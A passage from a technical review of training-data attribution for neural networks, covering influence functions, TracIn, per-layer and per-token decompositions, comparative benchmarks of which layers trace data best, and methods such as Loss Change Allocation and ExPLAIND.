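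Grosse and colleagues found the most influence in the upper layers for their factual queries, yet they see their results as agreeing with earlier work that located knowledge in the middle layers.

### Splitting by layer and token

A training sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so each layer's term can be split again:

influence(z, q) ≈ Σₗ Σₜ gₗ(q)ᵀ (Gₗ + λₗI)⁻¹ gₗ,ₜ(z)

where gₗ,ₜ(z) is the contribution of the token at position t. The result is a map with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Grosse and colleagues drew one for the science fiction passage behind the shutdown dialogue, with nine groups of layers and 512 tokens. Adding up a row gives that group's influence, and adding up a column gives that token's.

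The map is easy to misread because each value appears at the position where the model makes a prediction, one token before the word it predicts. If learning to predict "Tarsk" matters in the Velmora sentence, the strong values appear at "is". In a passage about the first US president, the map highlighted "President" because "George" came next.

A column doesn't show what would happen if its token were missing, because attention mixes information between positions. For instance, if attention collects a sentence's content at the full stop, the full stop could have the strongest values. To measure the effect of removing a token, Grosse and colleagues also tried leaving its prediction out of the loss or setting its embedding to zero.

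The researchers learned little from the signs of individual tokens' influence scores. Sequences with nearly all their influence concentrated on a handful of tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query, so the researchers normally skipped these when choosing examples. They don't know whether such sequences reflect errors in the method or real influence.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, so its depth is the number of passes. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Step-Decomposed Influence*, a method that splits a TracIn score among these passes.

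The shared weights have one gradient, but it is a sum with a term for each pass, φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_τ, where τ is the number of passes. By default, the method splits the query's gradient and leaves the training gradient whole:

influence at pass t = Σₖ ηₖ g(z; θₖ) · φₜ(q; θₖ)

Splitting the training gradient instead gives the same total but a different profile. Suppose one weight is shared across two passes, which contribute 3 and −1 to the training example's gradient and 2 and 1 to the query's. The gradients are then 2 and 3, and their product is 6. Splitting the query gradient gives 4 and 2, while splitting the training gradient gives 9 and −3. The first profile shows which passes of the query's computation the example affects, and the second shows which passes over the training example produced the effect. In an ordinary transformer the two profiles are identical because each layer has its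 own weights.

Storing a full gradient for every pass would take too much memory, so the method compresses each gradient during the backward pass. In a model with 135 million weights and 32 passes, the compressed scores had an average relative error of 3.9%, and ten times as many examples fitted on one graphics card.

Kaissis and colleagues first tested the method on a model that judges whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. For an alternating string, influence rose and fell every four passes. This led them to examine the model's activations, which cycled through four states. They then built a simple substitute that looked up the answer from the final state. It was right on every new alternating string they tried, which supported the mechanism suggested by the influence profile.

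For a chat model with 328 million weights on school mathematics problems, influence grew roughly geometrically from pass to pass. The last pass usually had at least half of the total, whether the model made 2 passes or 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its passes, but the pattern could also come from an error signal that shrinks on its way back from the output. If the signal halves at each pass, the last pass will have about half the influence and the last four about 94%, however many passes there are. Measuring the error signal at each pass would help decide between these explanations.

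### Do influence scores find the right data?

A layer profile of an influence score is useful only if the score itself is meaningful. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that it often isn't. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on data of known categories and checked whether the highest-ranked training example belonged to the same category as the query. They compared three gradient methods with representation similarity, which compares the model's activations on the two texts. The table shows the accuracy for Llama-2-7B.

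| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find harmful examples (20 of 40) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Find harmful examples (20 of 250) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Match emotion | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Match type of arithmetic problem | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, a random choice would have been right 8% of the time. The first two methods did far worse, which suggests a systematic bias. One possible cause is that a few harmless examples had very large gradients, which increase the size of their dot products with any query.

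Li and colleagues propose three reasons for the failures. The first is that damping dominates the curvature, which makes the score almost a plain dot product. The near-identical results in the first two columns support this for their experiments. They attribute this dominance to the curvature being zero in most directions, but training gradients lie mainly in the remaining directions, so damping must also be large compared with the curvature there. The second reason is that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged.

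The third reason is that the size of a change in weights doesn't predict the size of the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama's weights the same distance, 0.13, but the model then complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after the harmless data and 90.95% after the harmful data. This is a good argument against measuring effect by distance, but a weak one against influence scores, which multiply the movement by the query's gradient and so depend on the movement's direction.

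The test also assumes that the most influential examples belong to the query's category, which favours a method based on similarity. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. The models fine-tuned on examples chosen by representation similarity performed better on two of the three datasets.

Some of these failures may come from poor approximations, since Hong and colleagues later found that more accurate curvature estimates consistently gave better scores in their small networks. Training the same network twice on the same data also gives different models, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how the data affect the whole range of possible results. It derives influence functions as a limiting case of following an example's effect through the training steps, without assuming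 that the loss has a single minimum. On this view, comparing a score with one retrained model is a poor test, because chance differences between runs can hide the effect of a single example.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They removed every sentence they could find with a given grammatical feature or fact from the training data, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the queries that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong. They ranked sentences by the difference between each sentence's influence on the right answer and on a wrong one, then counted how many of the top ten were of the kind they had removed. The models were versions of GPT-2 small and medium trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

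| Query depends on | Best result among the influence methods |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, or words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

Even 26% is far above chance, because the sentences about one fact are a tiny fraction of the five million the researchers searched. K-FAC did best on grammar, and the plain comparison of gradients was consistently the weakest. However, an ordinary keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly.

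Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for a query about "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences with one name may be real influences, since a model can guess a frequent name without knowing the fact. Others look like artefacts, because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, which gave too much weight to very short fragments such as a place and a date.

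Surface features also affect influence scores for fine-tuning data. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that the similarity of two gradients depends on the format of the answers rather than the content of the task, so a multiple-choice question about chemistry could get a high influence score for one about history. The paper also reports that LESS, the selection method that uses Adam updates, favours examples in the same format as the query.

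Retraining can test the scores directly, but only in small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a check that used 270 models with 67 million weights, each trained with a different group of data removed. According to the paper, the check doesn't show whether scores predict how large a removal's effect will be. Scores for single sentences may also miss redundancy, where removing one sentence has no effect because the model can learn the same thing from many others.

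All of these studies tested total scores, and a total can be correct even when the layer terms contain errors that cancel out. A simple way to test TracIn's layer terms is to copy the model, apply the training step to one layer while freezing the rest, and measure the change in the query's loss. Repeating this for every layer gives a measured profile to compare with the estimated one. An influence function's layer terms are harder to test because the final weights in one layer depend on how all the others adjust.

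## Choosing which layers to use when tracing training data

For a model with 1.2 billion weights, the gradient of one training example takes up about 4.7 gigabytes, so the gradients of a million examples would take up about 4.7 petabytes. Many researchers therefore compute influence from only some layers. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is, on average, spread nearly evenly over depth, so a score from one layer leaves out most of the total. Such a score can still be useful if it ranks the examples roughly correctly, but experiments have produced conflicting results about which layers do that best.

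### Why the last layer was the usual choice

For years most researchers used the last layer, often without saying so, as Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, point out. Its gradients are the cheapest to compute, because the error signal doesn't have to travel back through the network. In a classifier that turns each example into a single vector, the dot product of two last-layer gradients also factorises:

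g(z) · g(q) = (x_z · x_q)(δ_z · δ_q)

Here x is the input to the last layer and δ is the error signal for the training example z or the query q. For a news classifier with four categories and 512 inputs to its last layer, a researcher can calculate every score from 516 stored numbers per example.

Two examples get a high last-layer score only if they produce similar inputs to that layer and similar errors. This can make examples hard to tell apart. A classifier that sorts news by topic may produce nearly the same last-layer inputs for two unrelated sports reports, since both have the same label.

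Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found evidence that the last layer alone is not enough to trace a training example's influence. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training image affected a classifier's accuracy on each test image. Retraining only the last layer, on features from an earlier training run, did not reproduce the influences they found by retraining the whole network. One likely reason is that the earlier run had already used the images left out of the retraining to form those features.

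### The cancellation argument

Yeh and colleagues gave another reason to avoid the last layer. Many examples can have large gradients on a weight but pull in opposite directions, so that the weight hardly moves. Each example then gets a large influence score through a weight that training left almost unchanged. They call this the cancellation effect and measure it for a set of weights W with the ratio

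C(W) = Σₖ Σᵢ ηₖ ‖g_W(zᵢ; θₖ)‖ / Σₖ ‖Wₖ₊₁ − Wₖ‖

The numerator of the ratio is the sum, over all checkpoints k and all training examples, of the gradient norm times the learning rate. The denominator is the total distance W moved between checkpoints. The ratio is high when large gradients produce little movement.

Their illustration uses a bias, an offset that a layer adds regardless of its input. Suppose a model computes f(x) = x·w + b, and each of 1,000 training examples has one feature that no other example shares. Half the targets are 1 and half are −1, and all the weights start at zero. Every example contributes a gradient to b, but these gradients cancel, so b stays at zero throughout training. Only one example updates each weight in w, and the weight ends at that example's target.

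An example's own weight and the bias b always have the same gradient for that example, so each contributes half of its TracIn self-influence. But training without one of the examples whose target is 1 would leave that example's weight at 0 instead of 1 and b at −0.001, so the bias accounts for only about a thousandth of the example's real effect.

Yeh and colleagues found the same imbalance in a small convolutional network that sorted news stories from the AG News dataset into four categories. The network had 21,222 weights outside its embeddings, including 102 biases. The total gradient norm was 12% larger for the biases than for the other weights, although the biases changed only about a sixth as much.

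To check whether the biases mattered, the researchers removed a test example's highest-ranked proponents from the training data, retrained the network and measured the change in its prediction for the correct class. That prediction should fall when proponents are removed and rise when opponents are removed. Leaving the 102 biases out of the TracIn score increased the average fall from 0.036 to 0.065 and the average rise from 0.011 to 0.046.

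They then computed scores from one layer at a time, leaving out the bias parameters. The table also gives the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two different examples, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Layer | Gradient similarity | Cancellation ratio | Change without proponents | Change without opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
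| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Tracing with the first layer alone worked about as well as tracing with the whole network. Tracing with the last layer worked badly. Removing the examples it ranked as opponents should have strengthened the correct prediction, but weakened it instead.

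Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to "shared logic" in the later layers, meaning features that many examples use. The similarity figures support this, but they are not evidence of cancellation. If all the gradients had the same norm, the last layer's average similarity of 0.23 would leave their sum with 48% of the length it would have if they all pointed the same way, compared with 19% for the first layer's 0.035. By this calculation, gradients cancel less in the last layer than in the first. High similarity may be the simpler explanation for the poor results, because a score that is nearly the same for most examples can't be used to identify the few that matter.

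The cancellation ratios come from four layers of one small network, and the third layer has a higher ratio than the last. Yeh and colleagues also limit their claim to classifiers in which all layers are trained. They say it may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned or when the model generates text.

### Influence through word embeddings

A score based on the embeddings might seem to measure only shared vocabulary. A text has a nonzero gradient only on the rows for its own tokens, so the score reduces to a sum over the words that both texts contain:

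influence(z, q) = Σ_w g_w(z) · g_w(q)

where g_w is the gradient on the row for word w. Each row's gradient depends on the whole text, though, because the error signal reaches it through every layer above. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Yeh and colleagues compared examples that all contained "not". The word contributed 0.34 for two examples that used it as a plain negation and had the same label. It contributed −0.12 when the labels differed, and only −0.05 when one of the examples used it in "not only".

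The sum also shows which words link two texts. One training comment contained both "lazy" and "end it". "Lazy" contributed −7.6 of the training comment's total score of −9.2 for one test comment, and "end" contributed −3.12 of its total of −3.45 for another.

The embedding score did much better than last-layer TracIn when Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT. On toxic comments, removing the embedding score's proponents lowered the correct prediction by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for the last layer's. Removing the embedding score's top ten examples had more effect than removing the last layer's top hundred. Part of this advantage comes from vocabulary, since removing examples chosen by a simple measure of word overlap combined with the output error signals lowered the prediction by 0.067. But on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the word-overlap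 measure had almost no effect (0.004), while a version of the embedding score that used each text's ten strongest positions lowered the prediction by 0.198.

Texts with no ordinary words in common still share the markers for the start and end of the input. Yeh and colleagues tested this by searching only the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap. Using the embedding score lowered the correct prediction by 0.018, compared with 0.006 using the last layer. The embedding score no longer worked without the markers and other frequent words.

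These experiments with BERT compared the embeddings with the last layer and left out the attention and MLP layers between them. They show that the embeddings can be a better choice than the last layer, but not that they are the best choice overall.

### Testing the middle layers

Vitel and Chhabra filled this gap with four models of 355 million to 7 billion weights and eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Unlike the deletion test, their experiment aimed to clean a training set that contains errors. It had five steps.

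1. Take up to 4,500 training examples for a task and flip 20% of the labels.
2. Fine-tune the model on them using LoRA, with the embeddings frozen.
3. Score every training example by its influence on 500 validation examples, using one part of the model at a time: the embeddings, a quarter of the attention layers or the final classification layer.
4. Remove the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores.
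5. Fine-tune again from the original model and measure accuracy on new examples.

They repeated this with ten random seeds and compared TracIn with the cosine similarity of gradients and with DataInf, a fast approximation to the influence function. For TracIn, the table shows how often each choice of layers beat the others on the same task and seed.

| Part of the model | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
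|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Embeddings, ten strongest tokens | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification layer | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The classification layer was the worst choice or tied for worst in all four models, as Yeh and colleagues would have predicted. Their embedding score also performed quite well. Its ten-token version had the highest win rate on Llama and the second highest on Mistral.

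The case for attention layers is stronger with the other two methods. With cosine similarity on Qwen, the third quarter had a win rate of 0.61 and the embeddings only 0.19. DataInf did best in the second quarter on Llama and Mistral, but in the last quarter on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model. Vitel and Chhabra conclude that early and middle attention layers are the better choice in larger models. They couldn't compare DataInf with the embeddings directly because that calculation required too much computation.

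### Does cancellation predict which layers work?

In three of these models, Vitel and Chhabra also measured cancellation, with a version of the ratio that equals 1 when all the gradients point the same way. The embeddings had the lowest averages, between 2.2 and 3.5, partly because most tokens are rare and an embedding row that only one example uses can't show cancellation. In the attention layers, the ratio did not generally rise with depth. In Llama, it fell from 8.4 in the first quarter of these layers to 4.0 in the last. The classification layer gave the worst results even though its ratio was only 3.1.

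The correlation between a part's cancellation ratio and accuracy after cleaning was between −0.3 and 0.3. The share of flipped labels among the removed examples predicted accuracy better, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 when the scores were averaged. But calculating that share for real data requires already knowing which labels are wrong.

They also prove that weights with high cancellation can make a score more useful. Consider two weights, and a clean and a mislabelled training example:

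| | Gradient on weight 1 | Gradient on weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean example | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled example | −1 | −3 |

The clean and mislabelled examples' gradients on weight 2 cancel completely. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 on both weights, weight 1 alone gives the clean example a score of 2 and the mislabelled one −1, a gap of 3. With both weights, the scores are 5 and −4, a gap of 9. The gap grows because the gradients that cancel have opposite signs, so including weight 2 raises the clean example's score and lowers the mislabelled one's.

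The theorem guarantees only that some validation example like this exists, and its proof assumes that the gradients on the two weights typically agree in direction for at least some validation examples. It also covers only the size of the gap, not which example scores higher. With a validation gradient of 1 on the first weight and −2 on the second, the gap is again 9, but the mislabelled example gets the higher score. The result therefore refutes a general rule against using weights with high cancellation, but it doesn't show that such weights usually help.

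### When averaging hides the signal

When Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores, no combination of layers and method on Llama did better than removing 30% of the examples at random. Many mislabelled examples scored among the highest, so the cleaning step kept them.

An average can hide useful information if a few validation examples have very large gradients, so Vitel and Chhabra tried voting. Each validation example that the model classifies correctly gives 30 votes to the training example with the lowest score, 29 to the next lowest and so on down to zero. The method selects the training examples with the most votes for removal.

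This moved Mistral's classification layer under TracIn from rank 12 to rank 1 among all the combinations tested. Accuracy after cleaning rose from 71.0% to 83.8% on a question-answering task and from 74.1% to 90.3% on film reviews. But the layer shared rank 1 with ten other combinations, and its win rate of 0.75 was below the 0.84 for DataInf in the first quarter of the attention layers.

Most of the improvement seems to come from counting only the lowest-ranked training examples, not from leaving out the misclassified validation examples. A third method also left those out but added up each training example's full rank, and it raised the layer's win rate only from 0.27 to 0.32. The layer's gradients and cancellation ratio were the same before and after the change, so neither can fully explain its earlier failure.

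The layer itself may still explain some of the poor results. Llama's classification layer remained in the lowest rank with voting, and voting made cosine similarity less effective on Mistral. In the deletion test, Yeh and colleagues scored training examples for one test example at a time, so averaging over many validation examples can't explain the last layer's poor results there.

Voting eventually beat random removal on Llama when it used cosine similarity and a single LoRA matrix in layer 8 or 9. But Vitel and Chhabra chose these layers because they had worked best for finding flipped labels.

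### Other tasks favour other layers

The best layers to use depend on what the researcher is looking for. In a further test on Qwen and Mistral, Vitel and Chhabra looked for training examples of the same kind as a query, such as the same type of mathematics problem. Early layers did worse than later ones, and layers 20 to 24 were generally best. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) used gradients from different layers of LLaMA-2-7B to choose fine-tuning data for MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Gradients from the middle layers led to the most useful selections. The paper's measure for picking a layer, which combines the strength of the gradients with their stability under changes of wording, peaked around layer 15.

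A researcher can also use every layer and compress the gradient. Random projection multiplies the gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, while approximately preserving the angles between gradients. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared this approach with selecting a few of the 113 weight matrices in a model with 1.2 billion weights.

GPT-4o mini paraphrased 988 prompts and answers from the model's fine-tuning data. The task was to find the original of each paraphrase among five similarly worded training examples by comparing gradients. In a harder version, only the prompt was paraphrased, and the model wrote a new answer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table's rows for single matrix types are averages over the model's 16 layers.

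| Gradient used | Paraphrased answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Embeddings | 99.3% | 23.1% |
| MLP gate matrix | 99.2% | 25.6% |
| Attention query matrix | 97.6% | 25.5% |
| Attention value matrix | 98.0% | 19.8% |
| Best combination found | 99.8% | about 36% |

A search for the best combination repeatedly added whichever matrix raised accuracy most. With paraphrased answers, the best combination contained less than 5% of the weights. Random projection to 1% of the original size reproduced the whole gradient's similarities almost perfectly in that test, but also kept the whole gradient's weaknesses. Selection took about 4 hours of computing time, compared with 158 for a 1% projection, or an estimated 53 if there had been room to store the gradients.

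The 36% accuracy is probably too high, because Hinterleitner and colleagues used the same accuracy they report to choose the matrices. With 988 questions, the best of 113 useless matrices could reach about 23% by luck, and repeated selection raises this further. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 20% to 36%, but a test on new examples would show how much of it is real.

The harder test also assumes that the original training example should have the most similar gradient. This is reasonable for a paraphrase, but a newly written answer may have little in common with the original, so a low score isn't necessarily a mistake.

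With new answers, the first and last layers worked best and the middle layers worst, almost the reverse of what Vitel and Chhabra found when cleaning data for the larger models. Attention value matrices did no better than guessing in the tracing experiments, but in the cleaning experiments a LoRA matrix attached to the value matrix caught the most flipped labels. Finding wrong labels and finding the source of a passage are different tasks, so there may be no best layer for both. The safest approach is to choose layers using known cases of the same kind as the real search, then check the choice on cases not used to make it.

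### Judging layers by their influence scores

*LAYERIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses influence scores to evaluate the layers themselves. For each transformer block, it calculates every training example's influence on the validation loss using only that block's gradients and curvature. It then sums only the positive scores to get one number per block for each task.

The meaning of this number is unclear. In one passage, the paper treats a low total as a sign that the block is well trained and therefore insensitive to individual examples, but in another it describes removing more weights from blocks with low totals to protect the better-trained ones.

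The first test of the method used a model in which each block has several small LoRA modules, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Askari and colleagues distributed 160 experts over the blocks of Mistral-7B according to the influence scores. The best of their three variants averaged 82.27% accuracy on five tasks, compared with 80.97% for the best competing allocation and 80.45% for five experts in every block.

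The second test used the scores to decide how many weights to remove from each block, with half the weights removed overall. The gains were smaller. Average accuracy on Mistral-7B was 58.81%, against 58.52% for removing the same share from every block. On Gemma-7B it was 45.62%, against 45.45% for the next best method, though that method did better with two of the three pruning techniques.

These results suggest that the scores contain some useful information about layers, especially for distributing experts. But the allocation depends heavily on the influence method. Askari and colleagues normally used DataInf. When they switched to TracIn, the correlation between the two allocations ranged from −0.69 to 0.44 across the five tasks. They conclude that TracIn fails to measure layer quality, but disagreement alone can't show which method is wrong. Training models with TracIn's allocations would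 be a fairer test. The allocations may differ because TracIn gives more weight to blocks with large gradients, while DataInf partly corrects for gradient size.

### Useful gradients from weights that never changed

A layer can be good for finding training data without storing what the model learned from it. Frozen embeddings are the clearest evidence. Vitel and Chhabra froze the embeddings during fine-tuning, so the embeddings couldn't contain anything the model learned from the fine-tuning examples. Yet on RoBERTa-Large they gave the best TracIn scores of any part of the model. Yeh and colleagues also froze the embeddings when they searched for comments with little word overlap, and they still found influential ones using the embedding gradients.

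A gradient on the embeddings depends on every layer above them, so the gradient on the row for "Velmora" could help a researcher find the sentence even if the row contains nothing about capitals and the link between Velmora and Tarsk depends on an MLP block halfway up. The gradients in that MLP block could be poor for finding the sentence if thousands of sentences about other capitals produce similar ones.

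## Following an example's effect through training

A gradient describes how an example would change the model at one checkpoint, but later updates can reinforce or erase that change. If a model trains on the sentence about Velmora at step 1,000 of 100,000, a depth profile from that step doesn't show how much of the change survives to the end of training, or in which layers.

For plain gradient descent, a short calculation shows what happens to the change. Imagine two training runs that are identical except that only one includes the sentence at step 1,000. Afterwards their weights differ by a vector u. On the next step both runs use the same data, but their gradients differ by about Hu, where H is the curvature matrix of the loss on that data. The difference in weights becomes

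u′ ≈ u − ηHu

and every later step transforms it again in the same way. With a learning rate of 0.1, a difference along a direction with curvature 2 shrinks by 20% at each step, so only 11% remains after ten steps. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, 99% remains.

The difference also spreads between layers. In the earlier two-layer example, the curvature was 2 for each weight and 1 between them. If the sentence moved only layer 1, so that u = (1, 0), one more step turns the difference into (0.8, −0.1). Layer 2 now differs between the two runs even though the sentence's gradient there was zero.

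*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) multiplies these transformations together to estimate how much examples from each stage of training still matter at the end. Gradients were typically large and unstable during the first 2,000 steps, and examples from that period still had substantial influence at the end, despite large drops along the way. Examples from the middle of training had less final influence than very early or late ones.

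### Loss Change Allocation

To follow layers through a whole training run, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided every change in the training loss among the weights that moved. LCA stands for Loss Change Allocation. The first-order estimate (distance moved times starting gradient) ignores changes in the gradient during the step, so Lan and colleagues used the average gradient along the way:

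L(θ′) − L(θ) = Σᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ) ḡᵢ

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and ḡᵢ is the average gradient of weight i on the straight line between them. This path integral is exact. In practice, the average was estimated from the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, with the middle one given four times the weight of the others, and more points were added where the error was too large.

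The table applies this to the three-weight network with weights 2, 0.5 and 1, for one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Layer | Distance moved | Gradient at start | Average gradient | Fall in loss, from starting gradient | Fall in loss, from average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −1.52 | 0.400 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.85 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
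| Total | | | | 0.525 | 0.411 |

The loss actually falls by 0.411, so the path integral assigns the whole change to the layers, including the part that comes from the weights changing together. Each layer's share still depends on the path, though the total doesn't. With the layers updated one at a time, layer 3's share would be 0.095 when updated first but only 0.071 when updated last, after the other layers had removed most of the error.

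Estimates based on starting gradients can be very inaccurate over a full run. When Lan and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, these estimates overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%, while the path integral's error was 0.03%. TracIn relies on the same first-order estimate. Garima and colleagues found a high correlation between estimated and actual changes, but correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this result doesn't rule out the same kind of error.

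At a typical step, barely more than half of the weights moved in a direction that reduced the loss. The share was 50.7% in ResNet-20 and at most 58% in any network Lan and colleagues tried. In ten runs of ResNet-20 with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers consistently increased the training loss over the course of training, while all the others reduced it. Measuring each layer's gradient norm or distance moved could not reveal this, because neither quantity has a sign.

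Lan and colleagues suspected that timing was the problem. Weights oscillate during training, and with the usual momentum of 0.9, each update uses gradients that are on average nine steps old. A layer that responds too late to changes in the others may keep moving the wrong way. As they lowered the last layer's momentum to give it fresher gradients, its contribution changed almost linearly from harmful to helpful, but the neighbouring layers helped less and some eventually became harmful. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final loss, whereas freezing the first layer made no overall difference because other layers helped less. A layer's contribution therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In two small digit classifiers, however, every layer helped.

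The layers also often learned most at the same time. In a three-layer digit classifier, Lan and colleagues found the 20 training steps at which each layer did most to reduce the loss on each digit. All three layers peaked at the same step 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when the researchers randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps.

*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to transformers. In the decoder, which writes the translation, higher layers contributed more to the fall in loss. In the encoder, which reads the original text, the first and last layers contributed most. Embeddings contributed very little, but Zhu and colleagues divided each group's credit by its number of weights, which lowers the figure for large embedding tables because most of their rows belong to words that rarely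 occur. They also used starting gradients, so their figures may contain the large errors that Lan and colleagues found.

### From weights to training examples

Loss Change Allocation shows which layers reduced the loss, but not which training examples moved those layers' weights. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) adds detail about individual examples by tracking the loss on each one separately and splitting its changes by direction in weight space. This groups examples that benefit from the same movement of the weights, but it doesn't identify the training data that caused the movement.

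The most direct solution is to log every weight change together with the text responsible for it. In an early experiment, researchers did this for three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia articles. The log took up 882 gigabytes, even without the embeddings. They then looked for words unusually common in the texts behind the largest changes to each neuron. One neuron in the top block's MLP changed sharply in response to texts containing "war". Setting its weights to zero changed the prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either with the neuron or without it. The method worked much less well in the bottom block, where removing a neuron typically affected a wide range of words, few of which matched the log.

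These models used stochastic gradient descent, so each text's contribution to an update was simply its gradient times a step size. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, derived an exact version for AdamW, which most language models use. Leaving out Adam's corrections for the first few steps, the derivation is short. Let m and v be Adam's two running averages, as before, with m taken before the step and v after it, and let g(z) be example z's part of the batch gradient. With the usual setting of 0.9 for m, AdamW changes the weights by

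θ′ − θ = −η (0.9 m + 0.1 Σ_z g(z)) / √v − ηλθ

where λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. This is a sum, so the update splits into one piece for each example in the batch, one for momentum and one for weight decay:

- u_z = 0.1 η g(z) / √v
- u_mom = 0.9 η m / √v
- u_decay = ηλθ

Now let Φ be the average gradient of the query's loss along the straight line from θ to θ′. By the same path integral as before, the change in the query's loss is

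L(q; θ′) − L(q; θ) = −Σ_z Φ · u_z − Φ · u_mom − Φ · u_decay

Each dot product is a sum over layers, so each example has a signed depth profile at each step. Adding up the steps gives the total change in the query's loss during training. Erasure also occurs here. If the Velmora sentence lowers the loss by 0.5 at one step and later examples raise it by 0.4, the method still attributes the full 0.5 decrease to the sentence and attributes the 0.4 increase to the later examples.

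Momentum spreads an example's effect over time. If v and the learning rate stay constant, the step on which an example appears includes only 10% of its eventual contribution to the updates, and it takes seven steps for more than half to be included. With a record of every step, one can trace each part of the momentum term back to the example it came from.

When Eichin and colleagues estimated each average gradient from 100 points, the sum reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With 10 points, it reproduced 74.8% of the classifications made by a transformer trained on arithmetic. They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, simulating one update at each of 37 saved checkpoints. The updates lowered the loss by 0.0006 on average, and the calculated changes were off by less than a ten-thousandth of that amount.

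The sum is exact, but it does not predict what would happen if an example were left out of training. The formula holds v fixed, although v depends on all the examples, and it takes the path of training as given. When Eichin and colleagues retrained an image classifier on random halves of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.06, about the same as for TracIn (0.05).

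### Sensitivity, update size and alignment

A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used this to divide each influence into three factors:

influence = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

The factor ‖Φ‖ measures the query's sensitivity to changes in the weights, ‖u‖ is the size of the update, and the cosine measures the alignment between Φ and u. A negative influence means that the update lowers the query's loss. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) splits the first-order change in a model's overall loss in the same way.

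Suppose a network has two layers with two weights each. The update u is the amount that training subtracts from the weights.

| | Φ | u | Cosine within the layer | Contribution to alignment | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (2, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.67 | −0.6 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | −1 | −0.22 | +0.2 |
| Whole network | length 3 | length 0.3 | – | 0.44 | −0.4 |

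The whole network has a sensitivity of 3, an update size of 0.3 and an alignment of 0.44. Multiplying these gives a fall in loss of 0.4. The change to layer 1 lowers the loss, while the change to layer 2 raises it.

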